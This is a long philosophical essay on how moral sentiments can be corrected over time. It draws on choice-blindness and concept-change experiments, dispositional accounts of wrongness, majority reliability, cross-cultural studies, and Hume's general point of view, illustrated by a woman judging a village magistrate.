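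Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would notice if someone gave them a false account of their own moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether it is wrong to shelter immigrants whom the government has ordered to leave.

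The researchers had covered part of the first page with a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off, revealing reversed versions of some statements. Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them, though two of the three were now reversed. A woman who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email would now appear to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

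Participants missed more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of participants missed at least one. Three raters, who didn't know what each person had originally answered, read transcripts of the explanations and unanimously judged that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal if they had given a strong answer, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9 they missed 31 per cent of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

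Some participants might have noticed the reversals but been too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants beforehand that they had no moral or political agenda and wouldn't argue with anyone's opinions. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and they accepted the word of anyone who then claimed to have noticed. If anything, accepting these claims should have made the count of missed reversals too low.

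Psychologists call the effect *choice blindness*, and Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) say in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated it in various domains. In the first experiment, as *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes it, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice, but on three of 15 trials the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. They missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time. People did a good deal better in the moral survey, but the two tasks differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that moral opinions are more stable than tastes in faces.

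The survey is awkward for sentimentalists such as Hutcheson, who said that we know by consciousness what we approve. Hall and colleagues remark that if people had moral gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements ought to have felt wrong to them. One possible reply is that ticking a box about email surveillance isn't much like disapproving of a particular person's malice, which Hutcheson was writing about. The survey included few questions about such malice. People may also have faintly sensed that something was wrong, but given more weight to a printed sheet with their own marks on it.

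That would make sense, because we usually have good reason to trust a written record over a vague feeling. But then the woman can't rely on her present feelings to warn her when she has the precedent wrong. She may even come to agree with the mistaken version. Taya and colleagues note that in some studies people's preferences shifted, within seconds, towards the option the experimenter had substituted. So if the woman wrongly remembers condemning the steward, she may produce reasons for condemning him and end up doing so sincerely.

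None of this shows how often people misremember their moral verdicts when nobody is deceiving them. But a diary is a good remedy when they do, as long as the diarist wrote each entry when she made the judgement and nobody has tampered with it. She should also record what she believed about each case, because "Praised the steward" won't help her much if she has forgotten that he had only a morning to act.

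### A threshold that moves

Even if the woman's diary is accurate, she may have started to count more things as wrong. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied how this can happen when clear examples of something become rare. They first showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the researchers made blue dots rarer after the first 200, and by the end these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students, who saw as many blue dots as before, didn't change.

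The researchers then tested moral judgement by asking participants to act as an ethics board and review 240 proposals for scientific studies, which other people had already rated from very ethical to very unethical. One plainly unethical proposal, quoted in Scientific American, would have required participants to lick a piece of frozen human faeces. After 96 proposals, some of the reviewers began to see fewer unethical ones. These reviewers were more likely to reject ethically ambiguous proposals in their last 48 decisions than in their first 48. Reviewers who continued to see the original mix were no stricter at the end than at the start.

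The woman may have changed her mind for a similar reason. Perhaps officials in her district used to take bribes openly, and the steward looked admirable by comparison. Now that bribery is rare, she notices failures to consult that she would once have let pass.

In further experiments with dots, the effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. Levari and colleagues didn't try warnings or payments in the ethics board experiment, so we don't know whether moral judges could resist the shift if warned about it. A judge who cares about being fair might try harder than a student looking at dots, but the students who were paid to be consistent also had a reason to try.

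Comparing each judgement with the last one wouldn't reveal a gradual shift. If the woman becomes slightly stricter every month, each verdict will seem consistent with the one before, even though she would now condemn half the people she praised ten years ago. A diary can help if she covers up the verdicts in some old entries, judges the cases again, and then compares her new verdicts with the old ones. Several differences in the same direction would suggest that her threshold has moved.

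But she still wouldn't know whether to move it back. Harvard University (2018) reports Gilbert's comment that this kind of change sometimes makes perfect sense, as it does for a doctor in an emergency room. Presumably he meant that on a quiet night the doctor can treat as urgent a patient who would have had to wait on a busy one. Levari and colleagues give the example of a shopper who should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce. But a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The woman's higher standard for officials may be like the doctor's, because she is now free to care about being consulted, or like the police officer's, because she is treating a small discourtesy as an abuse of power. To decide, she has to judge how much it matters that officials consult people, which is what she and her neighbour disagreed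 about.

The researchers say that the shift occurred in their experiments "when it should not have", because the task was to apply one concept throughout. That is reasonable for the dots, whose colour they could specify exactly. But they measured how ethical the research proposals were by other people's ratings. They could therefore show that reviewers had changed how they treated proposals with the same ratings, but not that the reviewers had been right at the start.

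### Which case came first

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, people's thinking about imaginary moral cases is highly sensitive to arbitrary variations, such as the order in which they see the cases. The entry cites 2012 work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman as evidence that even professional philosophers are prone to this. Many philosophers compare imaginary cases for a living, so this evidence suggests that practice is not enough to prevent order effects.

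Consistency reasoning may even help to produce these effects. Suppose the woman hears about the steward first, thinks of the people he saved, and approves. When she then hears about the magistrate, she can find no relevant difference, so she approves of him too. Now suppose she hears about the magistrate first, from someone who resents not being asked. She disapproves, and when she learns about the steward, she finds no relevant difference and disapproves of him as well. She is consistent both times, but she reaches opposite conclusions because she heard about the two men in a different order.

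The order in which she hears the cases can sometimes improve her judgement. Thinking about the steward first might draw her attention to something she would have missed about the magistrate, such as the danger of waiting another day. But she should then be able to apply that lesson to both cases. Once she has thought carefully about both men, it should no longer matter which she heard about first. If it does, she is giving extra weight to one case for no good reason.

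A diary would do little to solve this problem and could make it worse. The woman would write down her first verdict and then hold herself to it in the next case. Courts that follow precedent accept a similar risk in return for being predictable. Her diary might show that she judged the steward first, but not what she would have thought if she had begun with the magistrate. Experimenters deal with this by giving the same cases to different groups in different orders. She can't forget the steward and start again, but she could ask a neighbour who heard about the magistrate first.

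## The normal observer as a standard

If the woman asks one neighbour, she may get an opinion no better than her own. Hutcheson's second remedy for a disordered moral sense was to consult people more widely, by "representing the general Sense of Mankind". A sentimentalist can turn this advice into a standard of correction, on which an action is wrong if and only if it would arouse disapproval in normal observers under normal conditions.

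Philosophers call this a dispositional account of wrongness. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, an undiscovered theft is still wrong if normal observers would disapprove of it once they knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives such accounts a general form: an action has a moral quality if and only if a certain subject would have a certain response to it in certain circumstances. Most ways of specifying the subject, response and circumstances are absurd. In the encyclopedia's example, an action's wrongness depends on whether J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at it just after getting up. A sentimentalist therefore needs a reason for choosing normal observers as the standard.

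Colour seems to provide a standard for correcting judgements based on sentiment. *Are Moral Reasons Response-Dependent?* distinguishes applying "blue" to things that look blue to perceivers from applying it to things that look blue to perceivers in normal conditions. We seem to do the second and go by how things look to healthy eyes, so a man with jaundice who says his white sheets are yellow is wrong, even if he accurately reports what he sees. Hutcheson adds that we judge size and shape by how things look through a uniform medium and from not too far away, which is why we don't call a half-submerged oar bent.

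The woman could be mistaken in the same way. She knows that she disapproves of the magistrate, but she is angry and hasn't heard about the poison. If normal observers who were calm and knew the facts wouldn't disapprove of him, then he did nothing wrong and she should change her mind, though she couldn't learn this from her diary.

On the dispositional account, an action is wrong because normal observers disapprove of it. Their disapproval therefore differs from doctors' agreement that a child has measles, which is evidence of an infection she would have whatever they thought. *Response Dependence* calls the role this account gives to feelings "truth-determining", and rejects accounts that give them such a role.

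Normal observers may also disagree. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, discusses a version on which an action is wrong only if every observer of the right kind would disapprove of it. If the woman disapproves of the closure and her neighbour approves, and both are normal, then closing the well was neither permissible nor impermissible. Vallentyne can accept a few such cases, since common sense may be wrong to think that every action is either permissible or impermissible, but he says the account is implausible if there are too many. A sentimentalist could let most normal observers decide instead, but this gives the majority great power.

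### Three meanings of "normal"

How far the majority sets the standard depends on what "normal" means. It can mean usual, as when we say it's normal to be under seven feet tall. It can mean properly functioning, as when a doctor says a kidney is normal. Or it can be a compliment, meaning that someone is good at judging the matter in question.

If normal observers are just the usual ones, the majority's sentiments set the standard. In the imaginary village where nearly everyone approves of driving out strangers, driving them out would then be right, and a villager who objected would be mistaken. The majority could still get a particular case wrong by misunderstanding the facts or judging in a rage, because the test also requires normal conditions. But whatever most people would feel when calm and informed could not be wrong. It's also unclear whom to count. The villagers may be a majority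 in their valley and a minority in the kingdom, and we would need a reason to choose one population over the other.

If normal observers are those whose moral sense works properly, the majority can be wrong, just as most people in a town could have jaundice. This sense of "normal" is closest to what Hutcheson meant when he wrote of people "in good Health". We can often detect bad eyesight without deciding what colour things are. A colour-blind man can learn that he is missing something because other people reliably sort two pieces of wool that he can't tell apart, and he can confirm with an instrument that they reflect light differently.

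Someone's moral sense could fail a similar test. A man who reacted the same way to a deliberate push and an accidental stumble would miss a real difference. But a man who approves of malice and disapproves of kindness can tell them apart as well as anyone. We object to how he feels about them, and no sorting test would show that his feelings are the faulty ones. To call his moral sense unhealthy, we would need to know what a moral sense is for. Hutcheson believed that God gave us ours because God approves of kindness. Someone who appeals to evolution instead of God might say that a moral sense is for holding groups together, but the villagers' dislike of strangers might do that well.

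Hutcheson admitted that custom, habit, false opinions and company often deprave people's moral sense. Iwasa (2013), in *On Three Defenses of Sentimentalism*, argues that a distorted moral sense can't recognise its own distortion, so we need some external standard to identify it. This is not always true, since a man whose moral sense is distorted only about foreigners may notice that he condemns in foreigners what he excuses in his cousins. But if a whole village shares a distortion and applies it consistently to everyone, nobody there will find it in this way, and Iwasa's objection stands.

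If normal observers are the ones who are good at judging, the woman can't identify them without already knowing which moral judgements are right. An action is wrong if and only if perfect judges of wrongness would disapprove of it, but that doesn't show that wrongness depends on their disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a shape is likewise circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles would believe it was circular, and circles don't depend on our beliefs. Vallentyne suggests excluding such empty versions of the test by requiring that the observers actually exist. That gives her real people to consult, but she still has to choose between the usual ones and the healthy ones.

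People easily slide from one meaning of "normal" to another. Someone may claim that an action is wrong if most people would condemn it. If he is told that most of a town cheered at a lynching, he may reply that a lynch mob isn't normal. He has a point if the townspeople were drunk or had heard lies, because the conditions weren't normal. But if they were sober, well informed and typical, he is now using "normal" to mean people whose judgement he respects.

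### The lone reformer

Suppose one man in a slave-owning society disapproves of slavery and everyone else approves. If the usual response sets the standard, he is mistaken until he persuades enough of his neighbours, and only then does slavery become wrong. This gets the order backwards, since he is trying to persuade them that slavery is already wrong.

A defender of the test has a stronger case if he emphasises normal conditions. In 1788, British abolitionists published a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed how tightly traders packed people below deck. A reformer who publishes such a plan may be right even though almost everyone disagrees with him, if he correctly predicts how they would feel once they knew more. The dispositional account explains quite well why he would show them a picture.

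However, the captain of a slave ship had seen the hold for himself. If he and most other people knew everything about the trade and calmly approved of it, the reformer could no longer predict that people would condemn it once they were informed and calm. A defender of the normal observer standard can only reply that there are no such majorities, or use "normal" in some sense other than the usual one and say that these people aren't normal.

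Iwasa imagines that 95 per cent of people approve of killing animals for human consumption and convenience, while 5 per cent disapprove. He thinks the minority may well be right, because people made moral progress when they extended their sympathy to slaves, and extending it to animals would be progress too. The example illustrates that we don't usually treat a count of opinions as final. But Iwasa relies on his readers to agree that wider sympathy is better. A sentimentalist can answer that this agreement is a widely shared feeling, so it doesn't show that we have a standard independent of feeling.

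### A powder that tastes bitter to some people

People sometimes disagree even when none of them is ill, ignorant or careless. In 1931, the chemist Fox was putting powdered phenylthiocarbamide into a bottle when some of it flew into the air. A colleague complained of the bitter taste, but Fox tasted nothing. Bartoshuk (2000), in *Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals*, reports that Fox and the geneticist Blakeslee then tested more than 2,500 people at a scientific meeting. The powder tasted bitter to 65.5 per cent and had no taste for 28 per cent, while the rest reported other tastes. Later researchers traced the difference largely to variants of one taste receptor gene.

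The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used this substance in the 1960s to raise a problem for dispositional accounts of taste. If the usual response sets the standard, the powder is bitter. But if the people who can taste it had no more children, and those who can't had many, it would eventually become tasteless without itself changing. Appealing to properly functioning observers doesn't help us choose, because both groups are healthy. Nor can we treat the tasters as better judges because they can detect the powder in a glass of water and the others can't. Detecting the powder doesn't show that it is really bitter, any more than a dog's reaction to a whistle shows that the whistle is really unpleasant.

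The sensible response is to say that the powder is bitter to some people and not to others, and nobody loses anything by no longer asking whether it is simply bitter. This solution works less well for the woman and her neighbour. They could say that the magistrate's failure to consult anyone was wrong to her but not to her neighbour. But the village may still have to decide whether to dismiss the magistrate, and it can't dismiss him for her and keep him for the neighbour. She also thinks her neighbour is mistaken, which tasters don't usually think about people who can't taste the powder.

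### Fixing the standard to our own responses

Bennett's problem is worse when everyone's moral feelings change together. Vallentyne imagines a change in the atmosphere that makes people approve of torture for fun. If people's responses at the time set the standard, such torture would be permissible. He finds this crazy, and most readers will agree that the people would have become depraved and that torture would be just as wrong as before.

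Many sentimentalists repair the test by tying it to the responses that normal observers actually have now. To find out whether torture would be wrong after the change in the atmosphere, we judge that future torture by our present responses, not by how people would feel about it then. We disapprove of it, so it would be wrong, and the people who approved of it would be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* credits a move of this kind to the philosopher David Wiggins and applies it to a population that comes to approve of slavery.

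Vallentyne thinks the unrepaired test is still useful when we want to judge an agent from his own point of view, because how people in his society would have responded may then be relevant. We might blame a man less for keeping slaves if he had never met anyone who objected. But we can blame him less without saying that keeping slaves was permissible.

The repair prevents any future change in our feelings, whether corruption or improvement, from affecting what counts as wrong. Suppose that people 300 years from now are calm and informed and disapprove of something that we would approve of even if we were calm and informed. According to the repaired test, they are wrong and we are right. A slave owner in 1700 could have repaired his own test in the same way and dismissed the abolitionists in advance as victims of a general decline. If "wrong" refers to the responses of his time when he uses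 it, and to the responses of our time when we use it, we don't even contradict him when we say that slavery was wrong. We could insist that only our responses count, but we would need a better reason than that they are ours.

Vallentyne has a different objection, that the repaired test no longer makes wrongness depend on feelings. He compares it with defining water as the clear stuff that we actually drink and that flows in our rivers. We discover that this stuff is H2O, so "water" refers to H2O even in an imaginary world where people drink something else. Similarly, if our actual disapproval turned out to respond to just one feature of actions, such as their failure to produce as much happiness as possible, wrongness would be that feature. Our feelings would have helped us find it, but an action could have it even if nobody had ever felt anything about such actions. Vallentyne concludes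 that the repaired test is a form of objectivism, though its defenders often present it as an alternative to objectivism.

His argument doesn't require that wrong actions have only one feature in common. If we disapprove of lying, theft, cruelty and neglect for different reasons, he counts having any one of the relevant features as itself a feature. He admits that this is a very generous notion of a feature, and a sentimentalist might object to it. Jesse Prinz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls immoral acts a "hodgepodge" with nothing in common except that we frown on them. If Prinz is right, we couldn't explain why some actions are on the list and others aren't without mentioning our disapproval. Wrongness would be independent of feeling in that it wouldn't change when our feelings did, but without our feelings the list would be arbitrary.

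### Blackburn's objections

Simon Blackburn, a leading quasi-realist, thinks values are too unlike colours for the comparison to work. One of his reasons, in *Errors and the Phenomenology of Value* (1985), concerns changes that affect everyone. If all blue things came to look red to all of us, he finds it plausible that the world would no longer contain blue things. But if everyone came to think it permissible to mistreat animals, it wouldn't become permissible, and we would all have deteriorated. Fixing the moral test to our present responses gives the result he wants, but it doesn't explain why we are so much keener to fix the test in this way for cruelty than for colours or bitter powders.

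Blackburn also points out that scientists can study the mechanisms by which we see colours, whereas we have no known organ for detecting wrongness. A sentimentalist can reasonably reply that we respond to actions through ordinary capacities such as imagination and sympathy. But this reply makes it harder to say what counts as a healthy moral sense. Nobody knows which part of the man who approves of malice is faulty, or whether any part is, whereas an optician knows which parts of the eye to examine.

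A further difference is that people could see which things were blue and not care. Blackburn thinks that moral judgement doesn't leave us free not to care, because to call an action wrong is to take a stand against it. The encyclopedia's *Moral Sentimentalism* quotes his later remark that such judgements are "more like verdicts than hypotheses" about how some other group would react. If the woman learned that 80 per cent of normal observers would approve of the magistrate, she could believe the figure and still ask whether to approve of him herself. Defenders of the comparison such as John McDowell partly accept this, and say that a wrong action *merits* disapproval rather than merely causing it.

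*Red, Riotous and Wrong* (McCauley 2007) tries to answer another problem, raised by Elijah Millgram. A joke that was hilarious the first time isn't funny at the hundredth telling. Moral responses can also weaken with repetition, so Millgram argues that on the colour model the hundredth holocaust would be less evil than the first. McCauley replies that the comparison with colour was only ever an analogy, that moral situations don't repeat as jokes do, and that a virtuous person's horror wouldn't fade. In the last reply, "normal" means good at judging. A simpler answer would be to count boredom as an abnormal condition, like having a mouth full of peppermint when tasting wine, but we can do this only because we already think the bored response to a massacre is the worse one.

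### How far to trust a majority

The majority's feelings might be evidence of whether an action is wrong, even if they don't make it wrong. Hutcheson expected most observers to recognise a kind action because he thought that people are more likely to judge truly than falsely when they aren't prejudiced.

The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows how much more reliable a majority can be than one person. If three people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. So the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With eleven people the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent.

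A majority can also be less reliable than its members. If each of eleven people has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding more people lowers that figure further. The majority's reliability depends on whether Hutcheson is right that people tend to judge truly, and on whether they judge independently.

Hutcheson was wise to set aside prejudice, because a shared prejudice undermines both conditions. Suppose the villagers judge two kinds of case. Two thirds concern people they have no strong views about, and each villager judges these correctly 80 per cent of the time. The other third concern a family that everyone in the village despises, and each villager judges these correctly only 20 per cent of the time. Each villager is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority vote among eleven villagers will be right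 in only about 66 per cent of cases, not 75, because it will almost always be right except about the despised family, where it will almost always be wrong. Consulting the whole village would never raise the figure above two thirds, and it would make the verdicts against the family look more impressive.

So if the woman consults eleven neighbours who all heard about the magistrate from the same angry clerk, she learns little more than what the clerk thinks. She should prefer a few people who found out about the closure in different ways, including some from outside the village.

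The theorem also applies only to questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the vote. Whether the water was poisoned and whether the magistrate knew are both questions of this kind, and a large group of independent people may answer them much better than the woman could. But suppose they all agree on these facts and vote on whether to disapprove of him. To apply the theorem to that vote, we need to know what it would mean for their disapproval to be correct.

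Someone who accepts the dispositional account could say that a response is correct if it matches the response of most normal observers. If 60 per cent of them would disapprove of the magistrate, eleven chosen at random will have a disapproving majority about 75 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic now describes an opinion poll, where a larger sample is a better guide to what most people feel but can't show that they are right to feel it. Hutcheson's argument therefore supports the majority about motives and consequences. To support the majority about the feeling itself, he needs his other claim, that people's moral senses are "pretty uniform".

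### Do people everywhere feel the same?

Hutcheson cited history and universal experience as evidence that people everywhere approve of kindness. He also appealed to children, who side with the kind characters in stories and detest the cruel ones before anyone has taught them about God or the law. He knew that some foreign customs, such as killing the old, seemed to refute him. Iwasa explains that he attributed these customs mostly to different beliefs about what makes people happy, narrow views of whose happiness counts, and false beliefs about God's will. People who kill their aged parents may act from apparent kindness, because they think they are sparing them something worse than death.

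This may often be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because he can always attribute a difference in moral feeling to a difference in belief. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving people in different places the same story and telling them what the character intended.

Barrett and colleagues (2016) studied the role of mental states in moral judgement in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two were Western. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes the study as the largest systematic cross-cultural experiment on the subject. Participants judged stories that included an assault, a theft and the poisoning of a well. People in all ten societies took intentions and mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but how much they did so varied a great deal between societies and also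 depended on the type of offence.

These results are a problem for Hutcheson's view that we approve or disapprove of an agent's affections. If he were right and everyone's moral sense were alike, people everywhere should care a great deal whether someone poisoned a well on purpose. He could reply that some people see an accidental poisoning as proof that the person didn't care enough about others. The researchers would need to ask about carelessness to rule this out.

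A study of Fijians by McNamara and colleagues gives him some support. They compared indigenous iTaukei Fijians on Yasawa Island with Indo-Fijians and with a sample of Canadians and Americans, to study how a norm based on the idea that other people's minds are opaque might affect moral judgement. The Yasawans judged accidental harms more harshly than the other groups did. But when the researchers prompted people to focus on the thoughts of the character being judged, the Yasawans' judgements changed the most. Perhaps they don't usually attend to what a person was thinking when they judge what he did, but respond to it when prompted. The groups would then differ in what they notice, but not necessarily in how they feel about it. This would still be a problem for the dispositional account, whose defenders would have to say whether attending to thoughts is part of normal conditions.

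In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse found more agreement. They searched ethnographers' reports on 60 societies for moral attitudes to seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. The attitudes they found were almost always favourable, and most of the seven turned up in most of the societies.

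The two studies are compatible, because people can agree on what is good without agreeing on how much it matters or when to excuse someone who falls short. We also can't tell what a society's members think of a brave man who defies his chief just from an ethnographer's report that the society values bravery and deference. The woman and her neighbour might both approve of all seven kinds of behaviour and still disagree about the magistrate. The neighbour may admire him for helping the group and think villagers should defer to him, while the woman thinks the well belonged to the village and he had no right to close it without asking. The imaginary villagers could also say they were helping their group when they drove out the strangers.

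People can also share a feeling but give different reasons for it. According to *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, people from collectivist cultures more often justify their moral judgements by convention, while people from individualistic cultures more often appeal to abstract principles. Two people who differ in this way might still feel much the same disapproval of a theft.

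If the usual response sets the standard, someone who poisons a well out of malice is probably wrong to do so, wherever he lives. The standard is less definite about someone who poisons a well by accident, and it may give no answer about an official who closes one without asking. Surveying her own village won't help the woman much if half the villagers are her relatives, who used the well, and the other half buy their water from the magistrate's brother.

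## Correcting for the judge's position: Hume and Smith

Hume and Smith would advise the villagers to correct for their own positions before anyone counts their opinions. The woman would try to see the magistrate as someone with no relatives at the well would, and the brother's customers would try to see him as someone who bought no water would. If they all managed this, they might come to agree, and their shared feeling would be a better standard for correcting one person's differing feeling than the majority's first reactions are.

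### Sympathy and distance

Hume needed a correction of this kind because he thought approval came from sympathy, a process that passes feelings from one person to another, roughly what we now call empathy. When the woman sees her aunt crying at the boarded-up well, she infers that her aunt is upset and forms an idea of the feeling. For Hume, an idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in being less lively. We always have a very lively impression of ourselves, and some of its liveliness passes to our ideas of people who resemble us or are close to us, so the woman's idea of her aunt's distress grows livelier until she is distressed herself. Seeing the causes of a feeling can start this process, as well as seeing its symptoms. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume says that he would feel pity and terror at a surgical operation before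 it began, just from seeing the assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons.

On this account, we approve of a character trait when we sympathise with the people it tends to please or benefit, and disapprove when we sympathise with those it tends to hurt. But sympathy weakens with distance. The woman feels more for her aunt than for a family in another county, and hardly anything for people who died of thirst in a siege a thousand years ago. Distance can even reverse the feeling. In *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, Sayre-McCord (2014) recounts Hume's example of watching a ship in a storm from dry land. While the ship is far off, we compare our situation with that of the people on board and enjoy being safe. Once it is close enough for us to see their faces and hear their cries, nobody could enjoy the sight.

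Hume considers the objection that we sympathise more with our countrymen than with foreigners, but approve of the same qualities equally in China and in England. If sympathy varies and esteem doesn't, esteem apparently comes from something else. He replies that every theory that bases approval on feeling has the same difficulty, because nobody takes as lively a pleasure in the virtues of an ancient Greek as in those of a friend. Burnet's theory avoids the difficulty because it doesn't base approval on feeling, but Hume still had to explain how unsteady feelings produce steady verdicts.

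### The general point of view

Hume's explanation is that we "fix on some steady and general points of view" and return to them in thought, whatever our own situation. The judge disregards her own interests and those of her friends, and sympathises with the people who deal with the person she is judging, whether or not she knows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, which calls this the common point of view, adds that she must also overlook luck. A generous man in a dungeon helps nobody, but we still approve of his generosity because such generosity ordinarily benefits people.

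In Hume's example, a master may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about. He doesn't conclude that the servant has the more admirable character, because he knows he would admire Brutus far more if he were as close to him as he is to the servant.

The general point of view changes the woman's question as well as her feeling. Hume thinks a single action matters morally only as a sign of a lasting quality, so she has to ask what kind of official the magistrate is. She must sympathise with everyone who lives under him, including her aunt, the children who would have drunk the water, and the people whose next complaint he will settle without hearing them. Her aunt's anger still counts, but no more than a stranger's would. She may find that officials who act quickly and consult nobody usually do their villages more good than harm.

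Hume compares this with sight. A beautiful face gives us less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't call it less beautiful, because we know what effect it has from nearby. This comparison has the same weakness as Hutcheson's comparison with apparent size. When the master corrects his feelings about Brutus, he replaces one appearance with another, and he has no independent measurement to show that the second is more accurate.

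He does have a practical reason to prefer it. Hume says that if each of us judged people only from our own position, we could never converse on reasonable terms, because we would constantly contradict one another, and ourselves whenever we moved. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, notes that these can't at first be strict contradictions. If "odious" just means odious from where I stand, the woman and one of the brother's customers can both be right about the magistrate. But their feelings pull them in opposite directions. Two parents may quarrel because each sympathises more with their own child, although neither is selfish. A common standpoint gives them something to appeal to.

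However, a village could get this benefit from other common standpoints, such as judging everyone by how he treats the oldest widow. People could learn to do this quickly and would seldom disagree about the results. Hume could fairly object that few people would care about the verdicts, whereas most of us have some sympathy with everyone who lives under a man's authority. So he can recommend his standpoint as stable, easy to share, and connected to feelings we already have. These advantages do not show that judgements made from it are more correct. The philosopher Rachel Cohon has argued that Hume was only trying to explain why our verdicts are so uniform. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, rejects her reading because Hume also writes of a "right or a wrong taste in morals".

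### When only the words change

Hume concedes that the method often fails to change our feelings. He says experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language when the sentiments are too stubborn. People seldom heartily love what is far away and does them no good, and they seldom forgive someone who opposes their interests, however justified he was. The woman may therefore learn to call the magistrate a good official and still hate him. Sayre-McCord reads Hume as holding that a moral judgement is based on sentiment but doesn't simply reflect what the judge feels at the time, so he doesn't think Hume is accusing such people of hypocrisy.

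But if the woman feels only hatred, it is hard to see how a sentimentalist theory can count her words as a moral judgement. Cohon identified two difficulties. First, "he is a good official" now looks like a prediction that she would approve of him if she stood somewhere else. We use reason to predict effects from causes, and Hume denied that we make moral judgements by reason. Second, since Hume thought that feelings don't represent anything, he can't say that the feeling she would have from the general point of view represents the magistrate more accurately than her hatred does, and she seems to have no reason to prefer that feeling.

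Cohon answers the first difficulty by arguing that we do feel something whenever we think about a person's character from the common point of view. The new feeling may blend with the old one, or the woman may have two separate feelings about the same man. This fits many cases. A doctor who detests a rival, for example, may also feel a grudging respect when she considers what he does for his patients. Cohon's answer is less convincing for someone who calls Brutus noble in an examination and feels nothing.

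Her answer to the second is that when we make moral judgements we also make causal ones, about whether a trait will produce love or hatred in other people and pride or humility in its owner. These causal judgements are true or false, and people who make them only from their own positions will make mistakes with serious practical results. If the woman assumes that everyone will come to hate the magistrate as she does, she may stake her savings on a petition that nobody else signs.

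This gives her a good reason to take up the common point of view, and part of what she thinks from there can be true or false in the ordinary sense. But those truths are about whom people will love and hate. The imaginary villagers who drive out strangers could correctly predict that a man who sheltered one would lose all his friends. They would not be mistaken about how his character affects his neighbours' feelings, but we would still want to ask whether they were right to turn against him.

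### Whose feelings count

The villagers also show how much depends on the people with whom the judge sympathises. Hume usually has in mind a "narrow circle" of those who deal with the person being judged. In *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy* (2018), Kelly explains that attending to this circle corrects the judge's partiality because the circle belongs to the person she is judging, not to her. But it can bring in other people's partiality. Loeb (2018), in *Stability and Justification, Another Look*, reports Kelly's worry that sentimentalists may endorse judgements which deny outsiders full sympathetic attention. A villager who is kind to his family and neighbours will please nearly everyone he regularly meets, even if he chases a stranger, who meets him only once, down the road. Hume does say that it shouldn't matter whether the people a man affects are our countrymen or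 foreigners, but this applies to how we treat the people in the circle, not to how wide we draw it.

Ben-Moshe collects further objections. A man may behave one way with his family and another with his clerks, so that no single circle knows what he is like. The members of a circle may themselves be biased. Two judges who sympathise with the same people will still do so to different degrees, because one is closer to them than the other. The woman, for instance, can try to sympathise with everyone who used the well, but she will find it easiest with her aunt, so her judgement will still depend on how close she is to the people she sympathises with.

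One solution is a perfect judge, who would know everything about the magistrate's effects on everybody and sympathise with them all equally. Many readers have thought that Hume meant this, and that his judge is an early version of the ideal observer Roderick Firth described in 1952. Sayre-McCord argues that Hume didn't mean it and was right not to. Hume wanted a standard that would settle disagreements between actual people, and we can't become ideal observers or tell what one would feel. If the woman and her neighbour disagree about the magistrate's effects on everyone, they will disagree in the same way about what someone who knew all the effects would feel. They do much better with a question they can both investigate, such as how an official of this kind usually affects the people under him.

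Sayre-McCord admits that this isn't conclusive, since two people who each did their best to guess the ideal observer's response might agree often enough. He also considers the objection that a standard ought to count every creature that can feel pleasure or pain. Hume would ask the objector what reason we have to care about those with whom we have no sympathy at all. That is a fair question to ask her, but an uncomfortable one for anyone who hoped Hume would tell the villagers why strangers matter. If the villagers truly felt nothing for strangers, he could point to no feeling in them that favours taking strangers into account.

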